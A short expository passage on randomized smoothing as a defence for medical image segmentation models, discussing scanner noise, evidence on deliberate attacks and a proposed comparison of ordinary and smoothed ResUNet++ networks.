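Defenders of smoothing also argue that smoothed models resist much larger changes than they can certify, which is very likely true of random noise. Suppose a CT scan contains scanner noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 on the 0 to 1 scale. This noise has a norm of 180, far outside any certified radius. But if the model already adds noise with σ = 0.25, the scanner noise raises the total standard deviation only to 0.251, and the vote should hardly change.

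There is less evidence on deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues report that their smoothed classifiers were much more robust than earlier methods, both to attacks designed against the defence and to types of image corruption they had not certified. Those models classified photographs and were smoothed over transformations, so the result may not hold for medical segmentation with pixel noise. The certificate's proof also allows the label to change just beyond the radius in the worst case, and nothing rules this out for a particular scan.

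Researchers could largely settle the question by running the attack test missing from the medical study on both an ordinary and a smoothed ResUNet++, with perturbation norms of up to 16. If the ordinary network failed at a norm of 0.5 and the smoothed one withstood attacks up to 5, smoothing would be worth having even with a small certificate. If both withstood attacks up to 5, a hospital would gain little from smoothing beyond the proof. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for medical segmentation.
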